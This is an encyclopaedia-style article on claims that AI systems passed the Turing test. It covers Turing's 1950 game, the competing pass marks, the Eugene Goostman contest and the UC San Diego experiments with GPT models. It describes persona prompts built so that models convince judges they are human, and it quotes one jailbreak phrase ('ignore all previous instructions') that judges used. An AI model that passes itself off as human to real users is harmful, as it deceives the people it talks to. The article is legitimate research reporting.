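# Claims that AI has passed the Turing test, from Eugene Goostman to large language models

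## Turing's imitation game and what "passing" has been taken to mean

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, at least one of which may be a computer program, and tries to tell program from person. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and for decades no program convincingly succeeded at it. Since 2014, universities, companies and newspapers have announced that various programs passed, beginning with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, and later including Google's LaMDA and several versions of OpenAI's GPT. These announcements rest on different games with different pass marks, and much of the disagreement over them arises because people use "passing" to mean different results. This is partly because Turing himself was less definite about what counts as passing than his reputation suggests.

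### The game in the 1950 paper

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a parlour game for three people, with no machine involved. A judge (Turing's word is "interrogator") sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair he may claim strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, but there isn't much she can do, because the man can also insist that he is the woman.

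Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as before. This question replaces "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. The machine's success is measured against the rate at which judges mistake a man for a woman, which Turing never estimates. He gives no percentage or time limit in his opening statement of the game.

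The players answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, a typewriter that sends its text down a wire. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so that a machine would not lose because of its looks, or a man because he runs slower than an aeroplane. The judge may raise almost any subject. One of Turing's specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness (the hidden player who answers) pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is off by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So the game rewarded humanlikeness, the match between a witness and what judges expect of a person, even when that required wrong answers.

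Turing's paper is less clear about whom the machine plays against. At first the machine takes the man's place, so its opponent is a woman. Some pages later, its opponent is a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in the paper, including one of two machines, and notes that Turing never specifies how many judges a sound result would need. Gonçalves concludes that Turing was varying the conditions of a thought experiment, as physicists do, rather than writing a laboratory protocol. The text supports this reading well. Turing raises the idea of trying the game at once on existing computers and collecting statistics, but sets it aside because his question was whether "imaginable computers" would do well. People who have run the experiment have had to supply the missing rules themselves.

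One of those rules concerns the number of witnesses. In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and a machine and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and must say whether it is a person or a program. The main game in Turing's 1950 paper has three parties, but he also mentions a version without the second player and compares it to the viva voce, an oral exam that tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a Shakespeare sonnet. When the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, and the witness handles that too. This conversation is much more demanding than the small talk of many later contests.

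### The forecast and the jury

The 30% figure that made headlines in 2014 comes from a different part of the paper, where Turing sets out his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. These computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine of his day.

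Turing's 70 percent figure is a forecast about the state of computing around the year 2000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected at the time of the Reading announcement that Turing never made the figure a condition of passing (*My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, 2014). Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues also separate it from the criterion in *Who are you?* (2026). Turing's text supports this reading. A judge who picks correctly seven times in ten does much better than chance, so it would be odd to say that the judge can't tell the human and the machine apart.

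Turing's last recorded remarks on the game point the same way. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between him, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the published summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the lone judge. Each jury judges "quite a number of times", and the witness is sometimes a man, so jurors cannot safely call every witness a machine. This looks much more like a two-party test than the 1950 game did. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) quotes Turing as saying that jurors "should not be expert about machines".

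Turing's dates make it harder to argue that 30% counts as "considerable", though he gave no number for the word. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, points out that in the broadcast Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Either he had pushed his forecast back by half a century in under two years, or he never meant the five-minute game of the year 2000 to be the whole test. The second seems likelier, though the broadcast doesn't settle it.

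### The record before 2014

The first famous candidate for passing the Turing test was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, though he did not build it as one. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. The program had no model of what the conversation was about, but some users treated it as if it understood them. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because it converses is now called the "ELIZA effect". Wellyanto and colleagues note that Weizenbaum objected to people reading ELIZA as a contender for the Turing test. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues designed to talk like a patient with paranoia, did go through explicit tests of whether judges could tell it from real patients. But paranoia can excuse a change of subject, and a judge who accepts that excuse gives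 up much of the freedom to probe that Turing's game allows.

Regular competition began in 1991 with the Loebner Prize. According to the survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), the contest introduced a limited version of the test alongside an unrestricted one, and the yearly prizes went to programs that passed the limited version. "Passed" is a generous word here, because the contest ranked its entrants by how humanlike they were, and the winner need not have fooled anybody. Stuart Shieber, an AI researcher who wrote a critical account of the contest, compared pursuing AI by fooling ever more naive people to pursuing powered flight by jumping higher on a pogo stick. When Aaronson put the comparison to Eugene Goostman in 2014, the chatbot replied with a remark about a joke involving a blonde.

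### Four senses of "passing"

With no pass mark in the original, at least four have come into use.

1. The 30 per cent rule: a machine passes if it fools more than 30% of judges in five minutes.
2. The guessing mark: a machine passes if judges choose it as often as they would by guessing. In a three-party test that means a win rate of 50%, the win rate being the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human.
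3. The human benchmark: a machine passes if it does as well as people do at some comparable task.
4. The loose sense: a chatbot has passed if it seems human to those who talk to it or read its output.

The same result can pass under the 30 per cent rule and fail under the guessing mark. A machine that wins 35 per cent of its games in a three-party test passes under the 30 per cent rule, but judges still identify it correctly in almost two games out of three, more often than they would by guessing.

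The human benchmark comes in two forms, one of which follows the wording of Turing's 1950 paper. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, describes the man who imitates a woman as "part of the protocol for scoring the test". On this reading, an experimenter runs two sets of games, one in which a man pretends to be a woman and one in which a computer pretends to be a human. The computer passes if it fools the judges at least as often as the men do, so the pass mark depends on the men's performance. If the men fool the judges in 20% of games, a computer that fools them in 25% passes, even though it fails both the 30 per cent rule and the guessing mark. If the men manage 45%, a computer that manages 35% fails, even though it satisfies the 30 per cent rule.

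Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges disagrees with Copeland's reading, calling the man-woman game a "red herring". Copeland's reading fits the 1950 paper better, since "as often" requires a comparison and the man-woman game is the only one the paper provides. It also has a practical advantage, because gullible judges raise the error rates in both games, so a machine gains less from them than it would against a fixed percentage. However, Turing's 1952 description of the jury doesn't mention the man-woman game.

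The other form of the benchmark is how often judges call real people human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025) reports a two-party test with five-minute conversations, in which judges took actual humans for human 67% of the time. They took GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), for human 54% of the time, and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 therefore scored well above 30%, slightly above 50%, and 13 points below the people. Reporting only that it "passed" leaves out which of these comparisons was used.

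A score of 50% also means less in a two-party test than it appears to, because a judge can call every witness human and give the machine 100% without telling machines and people apart. In a three-party test, each vote for the machine is a vote against a person, so a 50% win rate is both what guessing would produce and a tie with the human witnesses. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 in a three-party test, which is therefore a stronger result than 73% would be in a two-party test.

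Sample size matters especially when passing means that judges do no better than guessing, because in a small enough experiment almost any result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues built a program to impersonate one of their team to friends and colleagues, and the judges preferred the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. The program's 35% win rate is not statistically different from guessing. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive, though an announcement could have called it a pass.

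None of these marks specifies who should judge. Rapaport contrasts "credulous" judges, ordinary people having a friendly chat, with "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for the features of intelligence they expect a machine to lack. A program can pass with the first group and fail with the second. Turing asked for average judges, which counts against requiring experts, but his sonnet examination is more probing than a friendly chat.

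### Passing without a test

In the loose sense, a program can pass the Turing test without a judge. In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that its conversational language model LaMDA was sentient. According to Fortune's *Google AI researchers sentient chatbot claims ridiculed by experts* (2022), AI researchers on Twitter agreed that it was not, but disagreed about who bore some of the blame for his mistake. Several commentators rejected the claim of sentience but still said that LaMDA had passed the Turing test. TechRadar's *Google AI shares our wants and needs* (2022) denied that LaMDA was sentient but called it "clearly passing the Turing test". On 17 June the Washington Post published *Google's AI passed a famous test* (2022), whose full headline adds that LaMDA had shown the test to be broken, on the ground that "what it really measures is deception".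 But Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, and no judge was asked to choose between it and a hidden human, so the episode did not involve the kind of deception the game measures. It is better described as an example of the ELIZA effect.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media in late 2023 that the Turing test "went whooshing by" while people mostly carried on with their lives. He cited no experiment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, replied that there was data, in which humans were still ahead and ELIZA had beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Marcus had the better case then on any of the stricter senses of passing, but Altman may not have meant any of them. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he spoke of GPT-3 as the first glimmer of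 something like a "spiritual Turing test", which suggests he was describing how the technology felt rather than any particular game.

The Stanford claim of 2024 is harder to classify, because it was based on a real experiment. In *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, Stanford University announced that the newest ChatGPT "passes a rigorous Turing test". The economist Matthew Jackson and his colleagues had given the chatbots personality questionnaires and behavioural-economics games that measure traits such as trust and generosity, and compared the results with those of people. GPT-4 stayed largely within the human range and differed from the average mainly by being more cooperative. This is a sort of human benchmark, and a more careful one than anything in the LaMDA coverage. But it tests whether a program's choices resemble people's, without a judge conversing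 with a hidden witness, so a program could do well on it and fail Turing's game, or the reverse.

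## Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent rule

The 2014 announcement about Eugene Goostman, unlike the claims for LaMDA, was based on an organised three-party test with judges and hidden humans. A year later, the organisers published enough of the results for outsiders to check the claim.

### The event at the Royal Society

On 6 and 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor well known to the press for implanting a chip in his arm, ran the contest with Huma Shah, whose doctoral thesis was on practical Turing tests. Five programs and 30 judges took part. In each game a judge typed to one human and one program at the same time, in side-by-side windows, and had five minutes in total for both conversations. Each judge played five games, one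 with each program, for a total of 150 games and 300 conversations.

On 8 June the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) declared that a program had passed the test for the first time. The release applied the 30 per cent rule and reported that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges "that it was human". Warwick and Shah's *Can machines think?* (2015) reported that the runner-up, Elbot, scored 27%. With 30 judges, that means Elbot convinced two fewer than Eugene. JFred scored 20%, Ultra Hal 13% and Cleverbot 7%.

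### The boy from Odessa

Vladimir Veselov, a Russian-born software engineer, and his colleagues had been working on Eugene since 2001. He described it in The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014) as a chatbot with predetermined answers, a few basic facts and an encyclopaedia to consult. When it had no answer, it redirected the conversation by asking a question. Eugene Demchenko, from Odessa, wrote the character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father.

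Eugene's age and nationality gave judges reasons to excuse the program's mistakes. Veselov said in the university's release that Eugene's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything", and a judge could attribute odd English to a foreign speaker. When one judge remarked that Ukraine was in the news a lot, the program replied that it had "dropped out of news with all this competition", which helped excuse its outdated information about the country. An RFE/RL interviewer pointed out to Veselov that Eugene still treated Leonid Kuchma, who left office in 2005, as the president of Ukraine.

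Many critics thought this was cheating. Even Gent (2014), an AI lecturer who defended the event, conceded that the entry had "gamed the system". But some of the criticism was factually wrong. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* accused the organisers of telling people that the computer was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Warwick (2014) replied in *How the Turing test was passed…and why it matters* that nobody told the judges Eugene was a teenager, and in the ten published conversations Eugene gives its age only once.

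Posing as a foreigner may have helped Eugene more than posing as a teenager. Of the six judges who declared it human, four thought it was a non-native speaker and two thought it was a teenager; one thought it was an adult native speaker. With so few judges, this is close to guesswork, and nobody ran the experiment that could settle it. According to The Aperiodical, John Barnden, the AI researcher who later adjudicated the 2014 event, said after an earlier contest that one would have to compare two versions of the same bot, one with its personality suppressed.

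### What a fooled judge saw

Warwick and Shah printed all ten games in which a judge failed to identify Eugene as a machine. In one of them, the judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene refused to answer "such a provocative question" and asked about her job. She said she was an actress and writer, and it offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious, which she found rude. In the other window, a woman was telling the judge about disappointing exam results. The judge decided that the woman was the machine and that Eugene was a human whose first language was not English.

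Another judge told Eugene, "I live in a prison of abstractions." It answered, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" The reply was a poor use of the keyword trick that ELIZA used in the 1960s. The judge still marked Eugene as a human teenager, and marked the man in the other window, who had sent only two short replies, as a machine.

A third judge asked the hidden human how many left hands she had. The woman replied, "The same as right hands," and the judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Eugene opened by passing on regards from its guinea pig. The judge never asked it a similar question and marked it "unsure".

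Warwick and Shah attribute Eugene's success to the way it took over conversations, as well as to its character and occasional spelling mistakes. They add that it often did worse in the unpublished games where the judge kept control. This seems right, but the short time limit also helped. The ten judges Eugene fooled each sent it between four and nine messages. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who judged at the event, estimated that a judge might average four or five exchanges with each witness, as Stuart Shieber reported in *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014).

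A chatbot can get through five exchanges with stock evasions, but Eugene's didn't last much longer than that when Aaronson questioned an online version. He asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered "Something between 2 and 4." Two questions later he asked how many legs an ant has and got the same answer. Warwick and Shah object that people who try Eugene online already know it is a bot, so they aren't running a Turing test. That is fair, but a judge who didn't know could have asked the same questions.

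### Whether Turing set a pass mark

The announcement amounts to an argument that Eugene passed Turing's test because Turing set the pass mark at 30% and Eugene exceeded it. Turing's 30% comes from a forecast about the year 2000, and Aaronson was far from alone in rejecting the claim that it was a pass mark. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, made the same objection in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He quoted Turing's "as often" sentence as the actual condition, and added that the result wouldn't be a first even under the 30 per cent rule, because PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972.

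In *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, published in HuffPost, Jack Copeland, like Proudfoot, relied on the half-century between Turing's forecast for 2000 and the earliest date he gave for a pass. This is the best argument against the organisers. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad requires much more, a system that nobody could tell from a real pen-pal over a lifetime. Turing never required this, though it may be a better test.

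Warwick first replied that five minutes and 30% were Turing's own parameters. "The 30% mark was clearly stated by Alan Turing," he wrote in an email quoted in RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014). Warwick and Shah gave a fuller defence in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that it is the only place where he gave figures for his game, and that this was "direction enough" after he had described the game so clearly.

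Warwick and Shah are right that anyone who runs the experiment needs a number and that Turing offers no other. They didn't make the rule up to suit Eugene, since their earlier paper on a 2008 contest, *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, already refers to "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate", which no machine reached that year. But Turing was predicting how well machines would do, not setting a pass mark. The organisers chose to use his figure as one, which was reasonable for a contest. Turing did state a condition, the comparison with the man and the woman, and neither of the 2015 papers discusses it. When Warwick and Shah answer Shanahan, they call him "just plain wrong" for linking the test to human-level AI, but they don't address the sentence he quoted.

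### Whether Eugene exceeded 30%

Eugene's score depends on how one counts the judges who couldn't decide. The organisers told the judges that each pair contained one human and one machine, but the score sheet let them mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. These are the ten verdicts that make up the 33%:

| Judge | Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | human | machine |
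| 3 | human | human |
| 8 | unsure | unsure |
| 10 | human | human |
| 12 | unsure | human |
| 19 | unsure | human |
| 20 | human | human |
| 21 | unsure | machine |
| 29 | human | human |
| 30 | human | machine |

Six judges called Eugene human and four were unsure. Warwick and Shah count all ten, because an unsure judge has not made what Turing called "the right identification". This is a defensible reading of Turing's phrase, and they rejected a looser count of 13 out of 30, which would have added three judges who spotted Eugene but failed to recognise the human. But the university's release required people to mistake the computer for a human, and only six of the 30 judges did so, or 20%, which fails the university's own rule. *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, the paper by Shah, Warwick and colleagues on their 2012 contest, listed the unsure verdicts separately from the "deceptions".

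Warwick and Shah themselves point out that counting "unsure" as a success allows a machine to pass by saying nothing. At the Royal Society, a technical fault apparently left Cleverbot silent for a whole game. The judge was unsure about it, and this counted as one of the two successes that made up Cleverbot's 7% score.

In the usual three-party test, the judge has to choose which witness is human. Eugene's win rate in such a test can be estimated from the published verdicts, though this calculation and those that follow are not in the organisers' papers. Judges 2 and 30 took Eugene for the human and the human for the machine, and judge 21 leaned that way. Seven judges gave both witnesses the same verdict: the five in the table, and two more who called both machines. If those seven had split evenly, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%. If all seven had chosen Eugene, it would have been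 33%, well short of the 50% that guessing would give.

Even if one accepts all ten verdicts, Eugene passed by only one judge. Nine out of 30 is exactly 30%, and the release required more than 30%. (In their later paper Warwick and Shah put the mark at "30% or more", which is closer to Turing's wording and would have made nine judges enough.) Turing's forecast was also about the *chance* that an average judge identifies the machine, and 30 judges are too few to show that Eugene's underlying rate of fooling them was above 30%. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 30 runs from about 17% to 53%. A program that fools judges 30% of the time in the long run would fool ten or more out of 30 in about 41% of such contests, and one with a true rate of 25% would do so in about 20%.

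Eugene's earlier scores can't show on their own that the program had improved by 2014. They are usually given as 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, which would make 2014 the latest step in a steady rise, but both fall well within the 2014 margin of error. The 2008 figure is also doubtful. Shah (2008) reported at the time that Eugene had come second after convincing one judge, a Times journalist, and according to The Independent it was Elbot that fooled three of the 12 judges, which is 25%. The 2012 contest, which Owano (2012) described in *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize*, also had 30 judges, but it mixed two-party and three-party games. The organisers found the three-party games harder for the machines, so the 2014 result may be a little more impressive than the percentages suggest.

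### How the story spread

The University of Reading's original release, which Phys.org carried as *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called Eugene a "supercomputer" and said that five supercomputers had competed. Eugene was a chatbot that people could talk to on a website. According to Vice's *Sorry, Internet, a Computer Didn’t Actually ‘Pass’ the Turing Test*, the Press Association repeated the word and the Daily Mail added that the computer "can 'think'". Techdirt collected 15 headlines on the story, including ones from the Guardian and the Washington Post, and three of the 15 contained "supercomputer". On 9 June, Wikipedia's page on the Turing test received 71,578 views, compared with a typical two or three thousand. The university later changed "supercomputer" to "computer programme" and noted the change, but it kept the claim that Eugene had passed.

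By 11 June Warwick was writing that "we should not overstate the results", since two thirds of the judges had not been fooled. Veselov had been more modest from the start. Aaronson quoted him as saying, "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise." Veselov defended the contest to RFE/RL as "really quite objective" and said that Turing had wanted ordinary judges rather than experts with trick questions. But he called Eugene "more of an entertainment technology" than a step towards artificial intelligence, and said that what had passed the test was, in a way, a literary and psychological creation. When The Calvert Journal asked him whether the result was a milestone, he said it would probably take five to ten years to know.

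## The UC San Diego experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The most substantial claims since 2014 that an AI has passed the Turing test come from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego who have run Turing tests on large language models since 2023. They have analysed thousands of games, whereas Eugene Goostman's result was based on thirty. They also registered their predictions before collecting the data in every study except the first.

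### The two-party tests

The first experiment ran on a public website, where volunteers questioned a single witness for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tested 45 combinations of model, settings and prompt, and analysed 4,730 games. The volunteers judged GPT-4 to be human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 49.7% with the best, which told it to be young, "kind of sassy", bad at maths and careless about spelling. They judged real people to be human in 66% of games.

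Jones and Bergen called this result ambiguous. The best prompt did no worse than chance, but it fell well short of the human score. The human score was itself doubtful, because the volunteers were unpaid and some pretended to be bots for fun.

A controlled study followed in 2024, with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once. GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for humans and 22% for ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* counts this as a pass because 54% was not significantly different from 50%. The older GPT-3.5, with the same prompt, scored 50%. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would do better, but the difference was not significant, so the score was not a sensitive measure of a model's capability.

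They then repeated the experiment with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4o scored 77% and the humans 71%. This was the first of their results to reach the human benchmark as well, although GPT-4o played only 63 games and its six-point lead is well within the margin of error.

### The three-party test

In a three-party test, the judge can compare the witness with a real person, rather than only with a general idea of what people are like, as in a two-party test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint from March 2025, reported 1,023 three-party games played by 126 psychology students and 158 Prolific workers. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*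 (PNAS) in May 2026, reports the same games and adds a new experiment with 15-minute games.

In the original games, the judge had a total of five minutes to talk with a person and a machine, each in one window of a split screen. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge, which is as few as some of Eugene Goostman's judges sent.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when given a persona prompt (written instructions to play a particular character). Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same prompt. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which played only without a persona, won 21%.

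The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against the workers and 45% against the students, while GPT-4.5 won 76% and 69%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they could test each other on campus slang and lunch spots. This can't be the whole explanation, since the students did better with all but one type of question.

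### The persona and the questions

The persona was a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and is "a bit nerdy and introverted". The prompt banned full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in contractions. Most replies were to be under five words, with occasional slang such as "fr" and "ngl". The model was told not to pretend to know much about the world, which gives a judge a reason to excuse its ignorance, as Eugene's age did. The rest of the prompt contained the rules of the game, the participants' pay and a list of recent news. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

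Models without the persona still received the rules, the news and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, so the gap between 36% and 73% comes from the character and its writing style.

Judges mostly chatted, making small talk in 61% of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst.

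Judges often gave vague reasons for their choices. One chose GPT-4.5 over a real person because "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Another chose ELIZA because the other witness, who was the real person, seemed too hostile to be human.

### How the verdict changes with the mark

The table below compares the raw scores with each pass mark. The human rate is available only for the two-party tests, because in a three-party test the human's score is 100% minus the machine's.

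| Test | Witness | Score | Over 30%? | At least 50%? | At least the human rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | yes | just short | no (66%) |
| Two-party, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | yes | yes | no (67%) |
| Two-party, students | GPT-4o | 77% | yes | yes | yes (71%) |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | yes | yes | – |
| | LLaMa, persona | 56% | yes | yes | – |
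| | LLaMa, no persona | 38% | yes | no | – |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | yes | no | – |
| | ELIZA | 23% | no | no | – |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | no | no | – |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 59% | yes | yes | – |
| | LLaMa, persona | 56% | yes | yes | – |
| | ELIZA | 17% | no | no | – |

GPT-4.5 passes under the 30 per cent rule even without its persona, with a score close to the one that made Eugene Goostman famous, but Jones and Bergen count that score as a failure.

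### What a score near 50% proves

Under Jones and Bergen's basic criterion, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A pass is weak evidence when there are few games, as in the 20 rounds that Wellyanto and colleagues ran. Even 6 wins out of 20 would count as a pass, because if judges guessed at random, the machine would do that badly about 6% of the time, and the usual cut-off is 5%. A machine that won 30% of 200 games would clearly fail.

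GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, or 42%, which was not significantly below chance. When the students' games are included, it won 50 of 141, which is significantly below chance. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against the students. This counts as a pass, but it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

The experiment included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention, since judges choosing at random would pick any program as the human about half the time. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time, so they were attentive enough to spot a crude program, though not necessarily skilled enough to spot a subtle one. Some of those who picked ELIZA were paying attention too, but thought it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

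GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, the best single result in the series, doesn't depend on any of this. The model won 185 of 254 games and scored far above 50% in both groups, which random guessing can't explain.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

GPT-4.5 could achieve a 73% win rate against real people because judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI write. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does, and seem less like their idea of AI. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

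One could object that 73% is a failure, since the test is supposed to show that judges can't tell machine from human. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed, so one might regularly beat the other. That's a fair answer, but the objection has some force. A judge who always chose the witness who seemed *less* human would have been right in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5. This suggests that the judges detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but misinterpreted it. They learned the results only after their last game, so they couldn't correct the mistake.

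### Who wrote the prompt

The researchers and a colleague wrote the persona, so perhaps they deserve the credit for the pass. In the 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference". They argued that people also wrote ELIZA's rules, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. The PNAS paper keeps both arguments but accepts that the failures without a persona are significant, because they suggest that models can't easily work out for themselves what will seem human. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen said that models "have the ability to appear human-like" but perhaps less ability to figure out what that would take.

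A Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can write their own instructions for imitating a person. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their study to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It produced instructions much like the UC San Diego ones, to use short replies, incomplete sentences and hesitations, and to avoid "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human's, which removed one possible clue and may have helped the machine.

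The researchers had predicted that ChatGPT would fail, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 three-party games in May 2026, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the 23 judgements that relied on it were right twice and wrong 15 times. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered. However, with 36 games the result is also compatible with judges being right about two thirds of the time, so the pass is much less secure than GPT-4.5's.

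### How long the games lasted

Five minutes split between two conversations leaves judges little time for probing. The 15-minute experiment was designed to address this objection. Judges couldn't end its 396 games early, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56%.

The passes don't depend on a five-minute limit, but extra time may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa and ELIZA are the only witnesses that played Prolific workers in both five-minute and longer games. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% with the extra time, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, though both rates fell. GPT-5's lower score is weaker evidence that extra time helped, because nobody knows how it would have done in five minutes.

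Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, think any time limit is a mistake. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 three-party games with no limit. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled one of them. They first posted this result in 2025, and in the August 2026 version they argue that the narrower margins in the 15-minute experiment leave open what a longer game would show.

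It is hard to attribute the difference to the lack of a time limit, however. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed the three-party test in San Diego. Its prompt asked for "formal language" and frequent grammatical errors in replies of up to two sentences, whereas the successful personas wrote in lazy fragments. GPT-4o, a later model, won only 21% of its five-minute games when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant effect of a game's length on the judge's accuracy, but there was only one error in the computer games, so an effect would have been hard to detect. They suggest that repeating the experiment may be worthwhile only after several more generations of GPT, and several have since appeared.

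Their most useful contribution was to run 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, the comparison in Turing's 1950 wording. These games provide a benchmark that Jones and Bergen lack. Judges were right in 16, so the men succeeded in 21, or 57%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the results of the two games, but the abstract and the statistics make clear which is which.) GPT-4-Turbo's 3% is far below that. GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% are both above it, but those scores came from different judges playing under different rules, so they may not be comparable.

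### Who did the judging

The judges in San Diego were ordinary people, and experts might do better. Jones and Bergen reply that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference to judges' accuracy. But the judges rated their own knowledge, and the evidence across studies is mixed, since knowledge and practice were both associated with better judging in the 2023 experiment.

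There is also evidence that people miss visible clues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a GPT model. More than 3,800 people took part in the whole project. Those who judged GPT-5's answers did somewhat better than guessing, but less so when asked to pick the human. A simple statistical model, using features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition, separated the same two sources with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people. These were single written answers rather than live conversations, so the clues may be fainter in a chat with a good persona. Still, judges can score 50% even when there are differences they could have noticed.

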